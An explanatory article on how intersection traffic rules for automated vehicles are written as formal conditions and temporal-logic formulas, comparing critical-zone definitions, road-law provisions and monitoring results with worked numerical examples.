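# Formal safety rules for vehicles crossing intersections

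## How signalled intersections and formal safety rules work

Formal safety rules for intersections define, in mathematics or logic, when a vehicle may be on the stretch of road where its path crosses other traffic. Engineers write them for automated vehicles because software needs an exact condition, whereas a human driver can follow a sentence from the highway code. Researchers also use them to judge driving, by checking a recorded or simulated drive against the rule.

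A car 4.5 m long is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a green light. It is 50 m from the intersection, which is 20 m across. On the far side, the last car in a queue is standing 3 m past the edge of the intersection. May the approaching car enter the intersection?

Even at a green light, a car may not have room to clear the intersection. If a 4.5 m car enters with only 3 m of free road on the far side and the queue ahead doesn't move, it will stop with its tail in the path of the cross traffic, which gets its own green some seconds later. The *Convention on Road Traffic* is a 1968 Vienna treaty whose member states must bring their road rules into line with it. Under Article 18(5), a driver must not enter, even on green, if traffic is so dense that the driver will "probably be obliged to stop" on the intersection and block the cross traffic. The car should therefore wait at the line until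 space opens. A person can see this at a glance, but getting a machine to do it, and getting somebody else to check that it did, takes a more elaborate method.

### Signals and stopping

Vehicles wait at the stop line, or stop bar in American usage. The signals divide time at the intersection into phases. *Signalized Intersections* (2004), an engineering guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, defines a signal phase as the green, yellow and red-clearance time assigned to one traffic movement or to several that run together. A movement is a stream of traffic going one way, such as eastbound straight ahead. Two movements conflict if their paths cross. Eastbound and southbound through traffic conflict, so the controller never runs their phases at the same time. It may run northbound and southbound through traffic together.

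Signals do not separate all conflicting traffic. With "permissive" left turns, opposing approaches have green at the same time, and a driver turning left has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic. A driver also cannot always tell from one signal what the others show. In the "yellow trap", a driver waiting to turn left sees yellow, assumes that oncoming drivers see yellow too, and turns in front of cars that still have green. A rule about conflicting traffic must therefore include the state of the conflicting signals as well as the car's own signal.

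Two intervals separate a green from the next conflicting green. The yellow interval, T_y, warns drivers that green has ended and red is near. During the all-red interval, T_ar, every approach has red, so a vehicle that entered late can get out before cross traffic starts. FHWA reports that US guidance sets the yellow at about 3 to 6 s and limits the all-red interval to 6 s. Traffic engineers have long disputed the right lengths. If the yellow is too short, some drivers cannot stop safely and run the red unintentionally, but drivers may treat an overly long yellow as extra green, according to FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals*. The 2004 guide cites a study by Wortman and Fox in which drivers entered later when the yellow was longer.

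Whether a car can obey a yellow depends on its braking distance B(v), the distance it needs to stop from speed v. At a constant deceleration b, this is

B(v) = v²/(2b).

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a braking deceleration of 3.4 m/s² in their examples, about a third of the acceleration of gravity. From 15 m/s, that gives a braking distance of 225/6.8, or about 33 m. The distance grows with the square of the speed, so from 20 m/s it is about 59 m. The formula covers only the time with the brakes on, so a driver or computer that takes one second to react adds 15 m at 15 m/s. The car in the scene, 50 m from the line, can still stop with about 17 m to spare, but at constant speed it uses up that margin in a little over a second.

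### What makes a rule formal

Under the treaty, a judge has to decide what counts as "dense" or "probably". A formal rule consists of variables that describe the drive and a condition on them, chosen so that every possible drive either satisfies the rule or violates it. For the approach to a traffic light, Bozga and Sifakis need two variables, the speed v and the distance d to the light, and the condition B(v) ≤ d. At 15 m/s and 50 m the car satisfies the condition, since B(v) is 33 m. At 20 m/s and the same distance it doesn't, regardless of the driver's intent or whether anyone else was near. The condition must hold at every moment until the car commits to crossing, so a single violation means the whole drive violates the rule.

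*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) formalizes the opening scene as a car at a given distance and speed, an intersection of given width, known yellow and all-red times, and an obstacle some way past the far side. One of its conditions is that the car's braking distance, from the speed at which it leaves the intersection, must not exceed the space between the intersection and the obstacle. With 3 m of space and braking at 3.4 m/s², the car must have slowed to about 4.5 m/s by the far edge.

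An exact condition can still be wrong or incomplete. Suppose distances are measured from the front bumper, and a car starts braking as its front bumper leaves the intersection at 4.5 m/s. The car meets the obstacle condition and stops right behind the last car in the queue without hitting it, but its rear 1.5 m still blocks the path of cross traffic. The condition only rules out a collision with the queue. To keep the intersection clear, the rule's author also has to ban standing still inside the critical zone, the part of the car's route where other vehicles' paths can cross it.

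A rule can also give wrong verdicts because it leaves out a variable. Under Article 6(4) of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, the instructions of an official directing traffic take precedence over the lights. A rule whose only input is the light's colour would wrongly classify a car that a police officer waves through on red as violating it. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled its fleet partly because of trouble at manually controlled intersections, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

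### Safety and progress

Most of these conditions forbid something. In computer science, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the terms in 1977. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) use exact definitions, in which an execution of a program is an infinite sequence of states and a property is a set of such sequences. A program satisfies a property if all its possible executions belong to the set. For a car, a state is the positions, speeds and signal colours at one instant, and an execution is a drive.

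If a drive breaks a safety property, the violation occurs within some finite opening stretch, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch. The progress requirement at an intersection, that the car eventually crosses, is a liveness property. A recording of the car in the critical zone while cross traffic has green proves a safety violation, but a recording that ends with the car still waiting at the line after an hour doesn't prove a violation of the progress requirement, because the car might go in the next second.

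A car parked 50 m before the light satisfies the rules against being in the critical zone at the wrong time, stopping there and running a red light, but it never crosses the intersection. It would break the rule "the car crosses within five minutes", which is also a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because nothing that happens after five minutes can undo the failure. The claim in the software newsletter Computer Things that a system which does nothing satisfies all safety properties is therefore slightly too strong. Rule writers can set a deadline for progress so that a finite recording is enough to show whether a car complied. The hard part is choosing a deadline that a car stuck behind a queue through no fault of its own will not miss.

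Real vehicles sometimes fail to make progress. In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a woman spent 50 minutes at an intersection behind two Waymos and finally called the police. Bozga and Sifakis give stopping before a green light and halting at a yield sign when the priority road is clear as examples of over-cautious driving, and they warn that such habits waste road space and can end in deadlock. But in the opening scene, the driver must stop before a green light, so the designer needs a test to tell the two situations apart. Bozga and Sifakis use a clearance condition. The car must remain able to stop at the line until the condition holds, and only then does it commit to crossing.

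### Proof, monitoring and simulation

A mathematical proof covers all drives that meet its assumptions. Bozga and Sifakis prove that if every vehicle follows their policies, the stretches of road ahead of each vehicle that they call free spaces never overlap, so no two vehicles collide. Their proof assumes that a separate perception module supplies a correct picture of the surroundings, that the visible range does not shrink as the vehicle moves, and that the control cycle is short (at most 200 ms if the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h). If an assumption fails on a real road, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car. Researchers also use computers for parts of such work, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys the use of proof assistants, which check each step of a proof, and model checkers,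 which search the possible behaviours of a model for a violation.

A monitor is a program that checks a single drive, recorded or still under way, against a formal rule. It doesn't need a model of how the vehicle makes decisions, so it works just as well on a neural network that nobody can interpret. Manas and colleagues describe how Maierhofer and colleagues turned provisions of German law and the Vienna Convention into formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events, first for interstates and later for urban intersections. A program can then check a trajectory against these formulas automatically. A monitor's result applies only to the drive it checked, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the recording.

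In simulation, the tester chooses the situations the driving software faces, including ones too dangerous to stage on a road. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* places the obstacle where the stopping condition holds with equality, so the car has exactly the room it needs. If the car crashes there, it missed a safe option. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) uses the same scene, a stationary vehicle just past a traffic light, and its critical case is also the one with the smallest safe gap.

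*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) is the Mobileye paper that introduced responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a model of the care each driver owes the others. It warns against relying on simulated mileage. Suppose a simulator matches the real accident rate for one driving policy. Engineers then change the policy, and with probability 10⁻⁸ the new one makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. Nobody modelled that confusion, because the old policy never provoked it, so the simulator is accurate for the old policy but wrong for the new one. This is a strong argument against using a simulator to estimate accident rates. It is a weaker argument against using one to test whether a car stops inside an intersection behind a stationary queue, because that test depends heavily on an accurate model of the car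 and hardly at all on the psychology of other drivers.

### Why crash counts are not enough

An alternative to formal rules is to drive a great deal and count the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. Showing that an automated car is as safe would therefore take more than a million hours of driving, or more than 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They think society will demand a car a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles to show. They argue that the count must start again if even one line of the planning software changes.

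Even 30 million miles without a death would be weak evidence. A system that kills at exactly the human rate has a (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 chance, about 37%, of driving a million hours without a death. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a looser bound of at least e⁻², or about 14%, which holds for any accident probability below 0.1. Reaching 95% confidence takes three times the distance. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains their best-known figure, 275 million miles without a failure, which is for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Mobileye's assumptions imply 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's figure is about nine times Mobileye's 30 million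 because the higher confidence level and the lower death rate each multiply the distance by about three.

Fleets have since begun to reach such distances. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, enough for a meaningful comparison of injury crashes. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 for average human drivers over the same distance. Deaths are harder to compare, because Waymo's most severe category combines them with serious injuries and its total mileage is under a hundredth of 30 billion. The November recall was also a software update, which by Mobileye's reasoning resets the mileage count.

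Crash counts would also leave out the car in the opening scene if it stopped with its rear in the intersection and the cross traffic waited or steered around it. A monitor with a rule against stopping there would flag every such stop.

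## The critical zone and the two rules about occupying it

Two rules govern how a vehicle may occupy the critical zone. Under the conflicting-green rule, the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose behaviour a rule governs) must not be in the critical zone while a movement that conflicts with its own has green. Under the no-stopping rule, the ego vehicle must not stop inside the critical zone. To apply either rule, a program needs to know where the zone begins and ends. Researchers draw the boundary differently, so a left turn can comply with a rule under one boundary and break it under another.

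### Where the zone begins and ends

The critical zone is the stretch of the ego vehicle's route between the first and last points where another vehicle's path can overlap the ego vehicle's. Its length is w. If the zone starts a metres past the stop line and the ego vehicle is L metres long, some part of the ego vehicle is in the zone whenever its front bumper is between a and a + w + L metres past the line, measured along the route.

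If the critical zone spans the full 20 m intersection, the front bumper of the 4.5 m car in the opening scene travels 24.5 m before the car's rear leaves the zone, which takes 1.6 s at 15 m/s. An 18 m articulated bus has to travel 38 m, which takes 2.5 s at the same speed.

Bozga and Sifakis define the critical zone by the signal. Each traffic light, stop sign or yield sign on their map has a "critical distance", the length of route it protects. At a crossing, this is the ego vehicle's whole route through the intersection, regardless of who else is there. At a yield sign, they count two vehicles in the area as a potential accident, wherever in it they are. They represent each vehicle by a single position and treat the crossing as finished when that position reaches the end of the critical distance. If the position is the front bumper, a 4.5 m car at 5 m/s still has its rear in the zone for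 another 0.9 s. Adding the vehicle's length to the critical distance solves this.

Other researchers define the zone for two vehicles at a time. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) uses a "collision zone", the region where two lanes intersect, represented as an interval on each lane. The ego vehicle may be in the zone alone, but if both vehicles are in it at once, that counts as a collision even if they don't touch. Because the other driver's behaviour is uncertain, the other vehicle counts as inside from the moment it could arrive at its fastest until it would have left at its slowest.

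Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, also compare vehicles in pairs, but they test the vehicle's whole outline. Their map consists of lanelets, which are short pieces of lane with a left and a right boundary. A vehicle is in another's "conflict area" if its outline overlaps a lanelet of the other's route inside the intersection, it is not driving in that lanelet's direction, and the two vehicles came from different approaches. A rear bumper that sticks half a metre into the lane is enough to count as overlap. The relation is one-sided. A car that has pulled forward can be in the conflict area of an approaching car, while the approaching car is not in the first car's conflict area because it has not yet reached the intersection.

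The finest division is in *Making intersections safer with I2V communication* (Grembek, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues, 2019), which proposes intersections that broadcast information to vehicles. A "guideway" contains all paths from one entry lane to one exit lane, and a conflict zone is the overlap of two guideways. Guideways depend only on the map, so software can compute the zones in advance. The team did this for an intersection in San Jose using OpenStreetMap data. In their worked example, a car turning right crosses seven conflict zones: two with other cars, three with bicycles and two with pedestrians on crosswalks.

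### One left turn, two verdicts

A 4.5 m car is turning left at traffic lights in a country that drives on the right. Its path from the stop line to the exit is 24 m long. Cross traffic from the left crosses this path between 2 m and 9 m from the stop line, oncoming traffic crosses it between 10 m and 20 m, and cross traffic from the right joins it further on. The turn is permissive, so oncoming traffic also has a green light. The table gives the result of the conflicting-green rule, first with the whole 24 m as the critical zone and then with a separate zone for each crossing movement.

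| Front bumper | What the car is doing | Who else has green | Whole-junction zone | Pairwise zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 m | Waiting for a gap | Oncoming traffic | Broken | Kept |
| 15 m | Turning through a gap | Oncoming traffic | Broken | Broken |
| 25 m | Leaving, rear at 20.5 m | Oncoming traffic | Broken | Kept |
| 8.5 m | Still waiting | Cross traffic | Broken | Broken |

In the first and third rows, the car is clear of every lane that has a green light, but this still counts as a violation under the whole-junction zone. The pairwise zones give the more sensible result in both rows.

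The second row is a problem for both versions. The conflicting-green rule forbids every permissive left turn in which the car crosses during the oncoming green, even if the nearest oncoming car is 300 m away. The rule suits movements that the signals separate completely. For a permissive turn, the oncoming movement has to be exempted and covered by a duty to give way instead. Maierhofer and colleagues use a rule that a car turning left must not endanger oncoming traffic. The turning car must not make the oncoming car brake, and the two must keep a margin of 1 s if the turning car goes first or 0.5 s if it goes second.

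With pairwise zones, the no-stopping rule must also specify which pairs count. The waiting car in the first row is in the path of cross traffic from the left, which has a red light. If all crossing movements count, the car has broken the rule. If only movements with a green light count, the car complies until the cross traffic gets a green light, then breaks the rule without moving.

Grembek and colleagues apply their zones to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 24 March 2017. A Honda entered the intersection on green, stopped, and then turned slowly left across three oncoming lanes. Its turn crossed four conflict zones, one for each oncoming lane and one for the crosswalk. Stationary cars in the first two lanes hid the third lane from the Honda's driver. An automated Uber Volvo that had entered on yellow came through the third lane at 38 mph, and the two cars collided.

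With a whole-junction zone, the Honda broke the conflicting-green rule as soon as it entered, just as every car waiting to turn does. With pairwise zones, it may never have broken the rule. The oncoming signal was no longer green at the moment of impact, so the answer depends on whether the Honda had moved into the oncoming lanes before that signal turned yellow. The conflicting-green rule protects a turning driver only from traffic that has a green light, so protection from cars still coming through on yellow has to come from the duty to give way.

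### What each rule prevents

The conflicting-green rule mainly prevents side impacts. When cross traffic gets a green light, some of its drivers arrive at speed without having stopped, and they would hit the side of a car still in the zone.

The no-stopping rule keeps the intersection open for cross traffic and limits how long a car is exposed to other drivers' mistakes. Grembek and colleagues describe a van that entered an intersection 6 s after its light turned red and hit a Google automated car. A car that crosses the 20 m intersection at 15 m/s is exposed to such a driver for 1.6 s, but one that stops there for 20 s is exposed for more than ten times as long.

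A driver can break either rule while obeying the other. If the 4.5 m car enters at the very end of yellow and crosses at a steady 5 m/s, it needs 4.9 s to clear the zone. With an all-red interval of 2 s, it is still in the zone for the first 2.9 s of the cross traffic's green, although it never stopped. If the car enters early in a long green, stops for 3 s behind a car that is slow to pull away, and leaves with 10 s of green remaining, it has stopped in the zone but was never there during a conflicting green.

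Proving that no collision can happen does not prove that the ego vehicle obeys the no-stopping rule either. In Haydon and colleagues' model, a drive can end safely with the ego vehicle stopped inside the collision zone and blocking the road, as long as the other vehicle has stopped short of the zone.

### The rules in road law

Road law regulates the decision to enter an intersection more than the time spent inside it. In the *Convention on Road Traffic*, the provision closest to the no-stopping rule is Article 18(5), which keeps the car in the opening scene at the line. The closest to the conflicting-green rule is Article 18(6), which lets drivers already in a signalled intersection clear it without waiting for the way to open in the direction they want to go, provided they do not hold up road users who now have the right to move. Article 18 does not forbid merely being in the intersection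 when the cross traffic gets a green light.

Under a similar rule in section 11(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, even a driver with priority or a green light must not enter a crossing or junction when traffic is backed up if they would have to wait on it. Section 22526 of the California Vehicle Code forbids entering an intersection or marked crosswalk, whatever the signal shows, unless there is enough space on the far side for the vehicle to avoid obstructing traffic from either side. In *Blocking intersections and pedestrian crossings*, New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, similarly states that drivers must not enter unless there is space for their vehicle on the other side.

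These wordings lead to different results when the queue is creeping forward. Suppose 2 m is free on the far side when the 4.5 m car reaches the line, and 6 m will be free by the time it has crossed. Under the Vienna and German provisions, the driver may enter because the car won't have to stop or wait. Under the Californian and New Zealand provisions, read literally, the driver may not enter because there isn't enough space yet. The space test has the advantage of explicitly accounting for the vehicle's length, since 6 m is enough for the car but not for the bus.

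The legal area is also larger than the critical zone. The treaty's definition of an intersection includes the open areas that a crossroads forms, so it covers corners that no vehicle's path crosses. New Zealand applies its space test to pedestrian crossings too. Only other vehicles' paths define the critical zone, so a car that has cleared the last crossing lane and stops with its rear on the crosswalk has left the zone. Its driver has still broken the New Zealand rule if there was no space beyond the crosswalk.

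### Drivers who wait to turn

Drivers turning across oncoming traffic often pull forward on green and wait in the middle of the intersection for a gap. If the critical zone covers the whole intersection, they break both rules. New Zealand law expressly permits this manoeuvre, which is a right turn there because traffic drives on the left. According to NZTA, a driver turning right at traffic lights may enter the intersection and stop if no other car is already waiting there to turn right, then complete the turn when it is safe, even if the light is no longer green.

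The treaty doesn't expressly permit a driver to wait in the intersection before turning, but its provisions together imply that drivers will do so. Article 16 requires a driver turning across the road to move as close as possible to the centre line and to let others pass on the road he is leaving. Article 18(6) then allows him to clear the intersection after the lights change. Article 18(5) doesn't clearly forbid the wait, because it concerns stops that obstruct cross traffic, and cross traffic has a red light while he waits. The Californian space test doesn't forbid it either if the exit is free.

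German courts have gone further. Under a 1971 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, a driver still in the intersection may clear it first, and cross traffic must wait even though it now has a green light.

A driver who uses the exception can still break the conflicting-green rule. The car in the table waits with its front bumper at 8.5 m and has to travel 20 m before its rear passes the 24 m mark. From a standstill, at an acceleration of 2 m/s², that takes about 4.5 s. If the last oncoming car passes at the very end of yellow and the all-red interval is 2 s, cross traffic will have had green for about 2.5 s by the time the turning car's rear passes that mark. A monitor would record a violation even though the driver has done what New Zealand law allows.

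A rule author who wants to keep the exception can define a waiting area that ends before the first oncoming lane and exempt one vehicle at a time there from the no-stopping rule. The conflicting-green rule needs its own exemption for the time the car takes to leave. Without one, the car could comply only by starting early enough to clear the zone before conflicting traffic gets a green light, and when it can start depends on oncoming traffic.

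### What the words leave open

The no-stopping rule doesn't define a standstill, and speed measurements are never exact, so a program needs a threshold for when a vehicle counts as stopped. Maierhofer and colleagues treat a vehicle as stationary if its measured speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero. They use this threshold for stop signs, where a driver must stand still for 3 s, but their rules don't cover congestion or waiting inside an intersection. In their recordings from two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, and many of the others rolled slowly past the line. Raising the threshold would make the stop-sign rule easier to satisfy and the no-stopping rule harder, so a value chosen for one may be unsuitable for the other.

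Whatever the speed threshold for stopping, a car can block the intersection without counting as stopped. At 0.2 m/s, a car counts as moving under this definition but takes about two minutes to cover the 24.5 m needed to clear a 20 m zone. A limit on total time in the zone would prohibit this. It would also allow a half-second stop, which the no-stopping rule treats the same as a one-minute stop.

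The duty to give way to pedestrians can conflict directly with the no-stopping rule. Under Article 21 of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver turning into a road with a crossing at its entrance must give way to pedestrians on it or about to use it, and must stop if necessary. Traffic signals commonly create this situation. In the right-turn example that Grembek and colleagues work through, a car turning on green has to cross a crosswalk while pedestrians have a walk signal. If the car stops short of the crosswalk, as the treaty requires, its rear may still be in the path of other vehicles, where the no-stopping rule forbids it to stop.

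The treaty's definitions don't settle whether yielding excuses the stop. A vehicle is "standing" while people get in or out or someone loads goods, and "parked" if it is stationary for most other reasons. The definition of parking excludes stops to avoid interfering with another road user, so a car waiting for a pedestrian is neither. Article 18(5) mentions only stops caused by the density of traffic. The sensible reading is that yielding is lawful, but a formal rule should state the exception explicitly. Whoever writes the rule must also decide how far the exception extends, for example whether it covers a driver who could have seen a long line of pedestrians before entering.

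The law and the formal rule also differ on when the duty applies. Suppose a driver enters with 6 m free on the far side, but a car turning out of the cross street takes the space and he has to stop in the intersection. He has passed the entry test in all four legal texts, unless he should have foreseen the other car, but he has broken the no-stopping rule. Another driver enters behind a full queue that happens to move off just in time. He has broken the Californian and New Zealand rules, and probably the treaty's, but has kept both occupancy rules.

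A monitor that checks only occupancy will therefore miss the second driver's violation, and one that checks only the entry decision will miss the first driver's. To keep a vehicle from ever breaking the no-stopping rule, a designer needs an entry test that accounts for the possibility that someone else will take the space.

Under Article 19 of the treaty, a driver must make sure before entering a railway level crossing that he will not have to stop on it. Once on the crossing, he must not linger, and if something forces the vehicle to stop, he must try to move it off the track. Article 18 imposes no such duties on drivers already in a road intersection.

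## Writing intersection law in temporal logic

A monitor needs each rule as a formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides writing this formula into two steps. Codification turns the legal sentence into logic, and concretization defines each term in measurable quantities, such as the speed below which a car counts as stopped. Mistakes in either step lead to wrong verdicts from the monitor.

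### Operators for time

Metric temporal logic (MTL) treats a drive as a sequence of snapshots, for example ten per second. At each snapshot, a basic statement such as "the light is red" is either true or false. The usual logical signs combine these statements: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". Temporal operators connect one snapshot with others.

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
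|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later moment |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later moment |
| X φ | next | φ holds at the next snapshot |
| O φ | once | φ held at some earlier moment |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ held at some moment, and φ has held ever since |

In metric temporal logic (MTL), an interval limits the time an operator covers, so F[0,1 s] φ means that φ holds at some moment within the next second. Maierhofer and colleagues chose MTL because plain linear temporal logic (LTL) has no intervals and so cannot express a duration such as a 3 s stop.

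An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car that never enters an intersection satisfies every rule about behaviour inside it.

### The two occupancy rules as formulas

The conflicting-green rule is

G (inZone → ¬conflictingGreen).

In English, the rule is that at every moment of the drive, if the ego vehicle is in the critical zone, no conflicting movement has a green signal. If each crossing movement has its own zone, the rule needs one copy per movement, with that movement's zone and signal.

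The no-stopping rule is

G (inZone → ¬standstill).

In English: at every moment, if the ego vehicle is in the critical zone, it is not standing still.

Neither formula needs an interval, but intervals can repair the no-stopping rule's handling of brief stops and of creeping cars. The formula

G ¬G[0,2 s] (inZone ∧ standstill)

forbids only stops of 2 s or more. It reads: there is never a moment from which the vehicle stands in the zone for two seconds on end. Against creeping, the formula

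G (inZone → F[0,10 s] ¬inZone)

requires any vehicle in the zone to be out again within ten seconds.

The since operator can express the German exception for drivers who are still in the intersection when the lights change. Let enteredOnGreen be true at the moment the vehicle enters the zone with a green light. The conflicting-green rule then becomes

G ((inZone ∧ conflictingGreen) → (inZone S enteredOnGreen)).

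If the vehicle is in the zone during a conflicting green, it must have been there ever since it entered on its own green. Under this version, a driver who enters lawfully and then lingers for a minute still complies. Writing S[0,40 s] instead would end this exemption 40 s after entry.

### From the German code to a traffic-light formula

Maierhofer and colleagues extract a rule from the legal sources, restate it precisely, choose the predicates it needs, and then assemble the formula. Their traffic light rule, R-IN2, starts from section 37 of the StVO, which requires drivers to wait before the intersection on red or yellow. Some drivers are too close to stop when yellow appears, so the team used court rulings and a legal commentary to restate the yellow part. Under the restated rule, a driver may not cross on yellow if the vehicle can stop before the intersection without braking harder than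 a limit they set at 4 m/s².

The formula needs a few predicates. Red and yellow refer to the light for the direction the ego vehicle is taking. CanBrake is true if the vehicle, braking at the limit, would stop before the intersection. PassingLine is true if the stop line is less than 1 m ahead now and no longer ahead at the next snapshot. For a vehicle going straight on, with shortened names, R-IN2 is

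G ((red ∨ (yellow ∧ (canBrake S ¬yellow))) → (¬onIntersection ∧ ¬passingLine)).

This formula means that a vehicle must not be on the intersection or passing the line when the light is red, or when the light is yellow and the vehicle has been able to stop ever since it turned yellow. The full formula repeats this for left and right turns, except right turns at a green-arrow sign, which allows drivers to turn on red after stopping. The priority rule covers those turns.

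The since clause is there to separate drivers who could stop when yellow began from drivers who could not. Under the usual meaning of "since", it does not quite do this. Suppose a car is 40 m from the intersection at 15 m/s when a 3 s yellow begins. At 4 m/s² it needs 28 m to stop, so the driver ought to stop. If he drives on, canBrake becomes false after 0.8 s. He passes the line after 2.7 s, still on yellow, but canBrake has not held ever since yellow began, so the "if" part is false and the formula reports no violation. Read literally, the yellow part catches only cars that are still slow enough to stop as they cross the line. One repair is to replace the clause with

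yellow S (yellow ∧ canBrake),

which is true if the car could have stopped at any moment during the present yellow.

R-IN2 also does not refer to the cross traffic's signal. The car that enters at the very end of yellow and crosses at 5 m/s satisfies R-IN2 but is still in the zone 2.9 s into the cross traffic's green. A monitor for the conflicting-green rule must also check the other movements' lights.

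### The "not endanger" predicate

Maierhofer and colleagues write the duty not to endanger another vehicle, which covers left turns across oncoming traffic, as a predicate with two parts:

- If the ego vehicle is in the other's conflict area, it does not cause the other to brake, and the other does not enter the ego vehicle's conflict area within the next 1.0 s.
- If the other vehicle is in the ego vehicle's conflict area, the ego vehicle does not enter the other's within the next 0.5 s.

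The time limits are written as F operators over the intervals [0, 1.0 s] and [0, 0.5 s]. Because F depends on future states, a monitor checking a recorded drive must read ahead. On a moving car, it would have to wait up to a second or rely on a forecast.

"Causes the other to brake" also needs numerical thresholds. It is true if the other vehicle's front is within 15 m of the ego vehicle's rear, measured along the other's lane, and the other is decelerating at 1 m/s² or more. These thresholds miss some dangerous turns. For example, an oncoming car is 30 m away and travelling at 15 m/s when the ego vehicle turns into its lane, and its driver brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle clears the lane after 1.3 s, the gap is 15.6 m, just over the limit. The oncoming car also remains more than a second from the conflict area, so the turn passes the test even though it forced the other driver to brake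 hard.

Conversely, if an oncoming driver slows gently within 15 m for an unrelated reason, the turning driver is in violation, because the predicate tests only whether braking and closeness occur together, regardless of why the other driver braked.

### What the evaluation says about thresholds

Maierhofer and colleagues used a monitoring program called Hydra to test the formulas on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. In the recordings, which come from intersections with signs but no traffic lights, almost all drivers followed the priority and left-turn rules.

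The 90% compliance rate for the stop-sign rule overstates how often vehicles that passed the sign obeyed the rule. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed the sign, and each counts as compliant because the "if" part of the rule is false for it. If at least half of the vehicles never passed the sign, the 10% that broke the rule make up at least a fifth of those that passed it.

The stop-sign rule is

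G ((passingLine ∧ stopSign) → O G[0,3 s] (lineAhead ∧ standstill)),

with a further condition that no traffic light is working. A driver who passes the line must once have stood still for 3 s with the line less than 1 m ahead. The sign's legal text only says that drivers must stop and give way, so the 3 s and the 1 m are parameters that the team chose. A driver who stops 1.5 m short of the line for five seconds, looks both ways and drives off breaks the formula. Besides the rolling stops, the recorded violations include drivers who stopped on the line or just past it.

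The traffic-light tests used SUMO, a traffic simulator, with random vehicle behavior and light cycles. About 18% of the vehicles broke R-IN2, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The formula treats a car that stops 20 cm over the line the same as one that drives through red at full speed. The 18% may therefore partly reflect where the simulator stops its cars, and it is a poor estimate of how many vehicles drove dangerously.

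Small changes in a parameter can also change whether a car breaks the rule. With the 4 m/s² limit, a car at 15 m/s can stop in 28 m. With the 3.4 m/s² that Bozga and Sifakis use, it needs 33 m. A car 30 m from the intersection when the light turns yellow must therefore stop under the 4 m/s² limit but may drive on under the 3.4 m/s² limit.

Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of MTL for measured quantities, reduces this problem. Manas and colleagues explain that it can score how far a drive is from breaking a rule. The car 20 cm over the line scores −0.2 m, and the car that drives through scores far worse. This helps with distances and speeds, but it gives no scale for the colour of a light.

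Maierhofer and colleagues' published rules do not cover congestion or waiting inside an intersection, the situations where the no-stopping rule matters most. They also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers.

### Blocked exits in spatial logic

Rules 170 to 183 of the UK Highway Code cover road junctions. The Code's closest equivalent to the no-stopping rule is rule 174, which forbids drivers to enter a yellow box junction until their exit is clear. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) formalizes rules 170 to 172 but not rule 174. Its method would suit rule 174 well because it describes stretches of road.

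Rule 170 tells drivers not to cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. An earlier version in LTL treated "there is a safe gap" as a single true-or-false statement, which leaves all the work to whoever programs it. The spatial logic describes the road ahead of the car piece by piece, with a "chop" sign, ⌢, between adjoining pieces. For a car E, a safe gap on the intersection is

(car E ∧ ¬crossing) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬crossing) ⌢ (free ∧ crossing ∧ length ≥ size of E).

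This means that the car's own space is before the intersection, with free road ahead of it before the intersection, and then free space on the intersection at least as long as the car.

In the opening scene this formula is true. The intersection is empty, and the problem is the queue on the far side. Schwammberger and Alves note that a car also needs a safe gap on the lane when it leaves the intersection, and the same signs can express one:

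(car E ∧ ¬crossing) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬crossing) ⌢ (free ∧ crossing) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬crossing ∧ length ≥ size of E).

This is the Californian space test in logical form, and in the opening scene it is false.

The formula describes a single moment and doesn't specify when it must hold. Schwammberger and Alves specify this with timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The automata check the spatial formulas before each manoeuvre. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) develops that approach. The model treats a pedestrian as a point that is either present or absent, and a pedestrian who wants to cross blocks the full width of the road.

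### Chinese traffic law in LawBreaker

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) cover far more law in *LawBreaker*. In China's road traffic safety regulations, they found 60 rules relevant to an automated vehicle. They could express 57 of them in their language, which builds on STL, and could test 24 in existing simulators. The rules they could not express include a duty to obey ferry staff, which they judged too vague.

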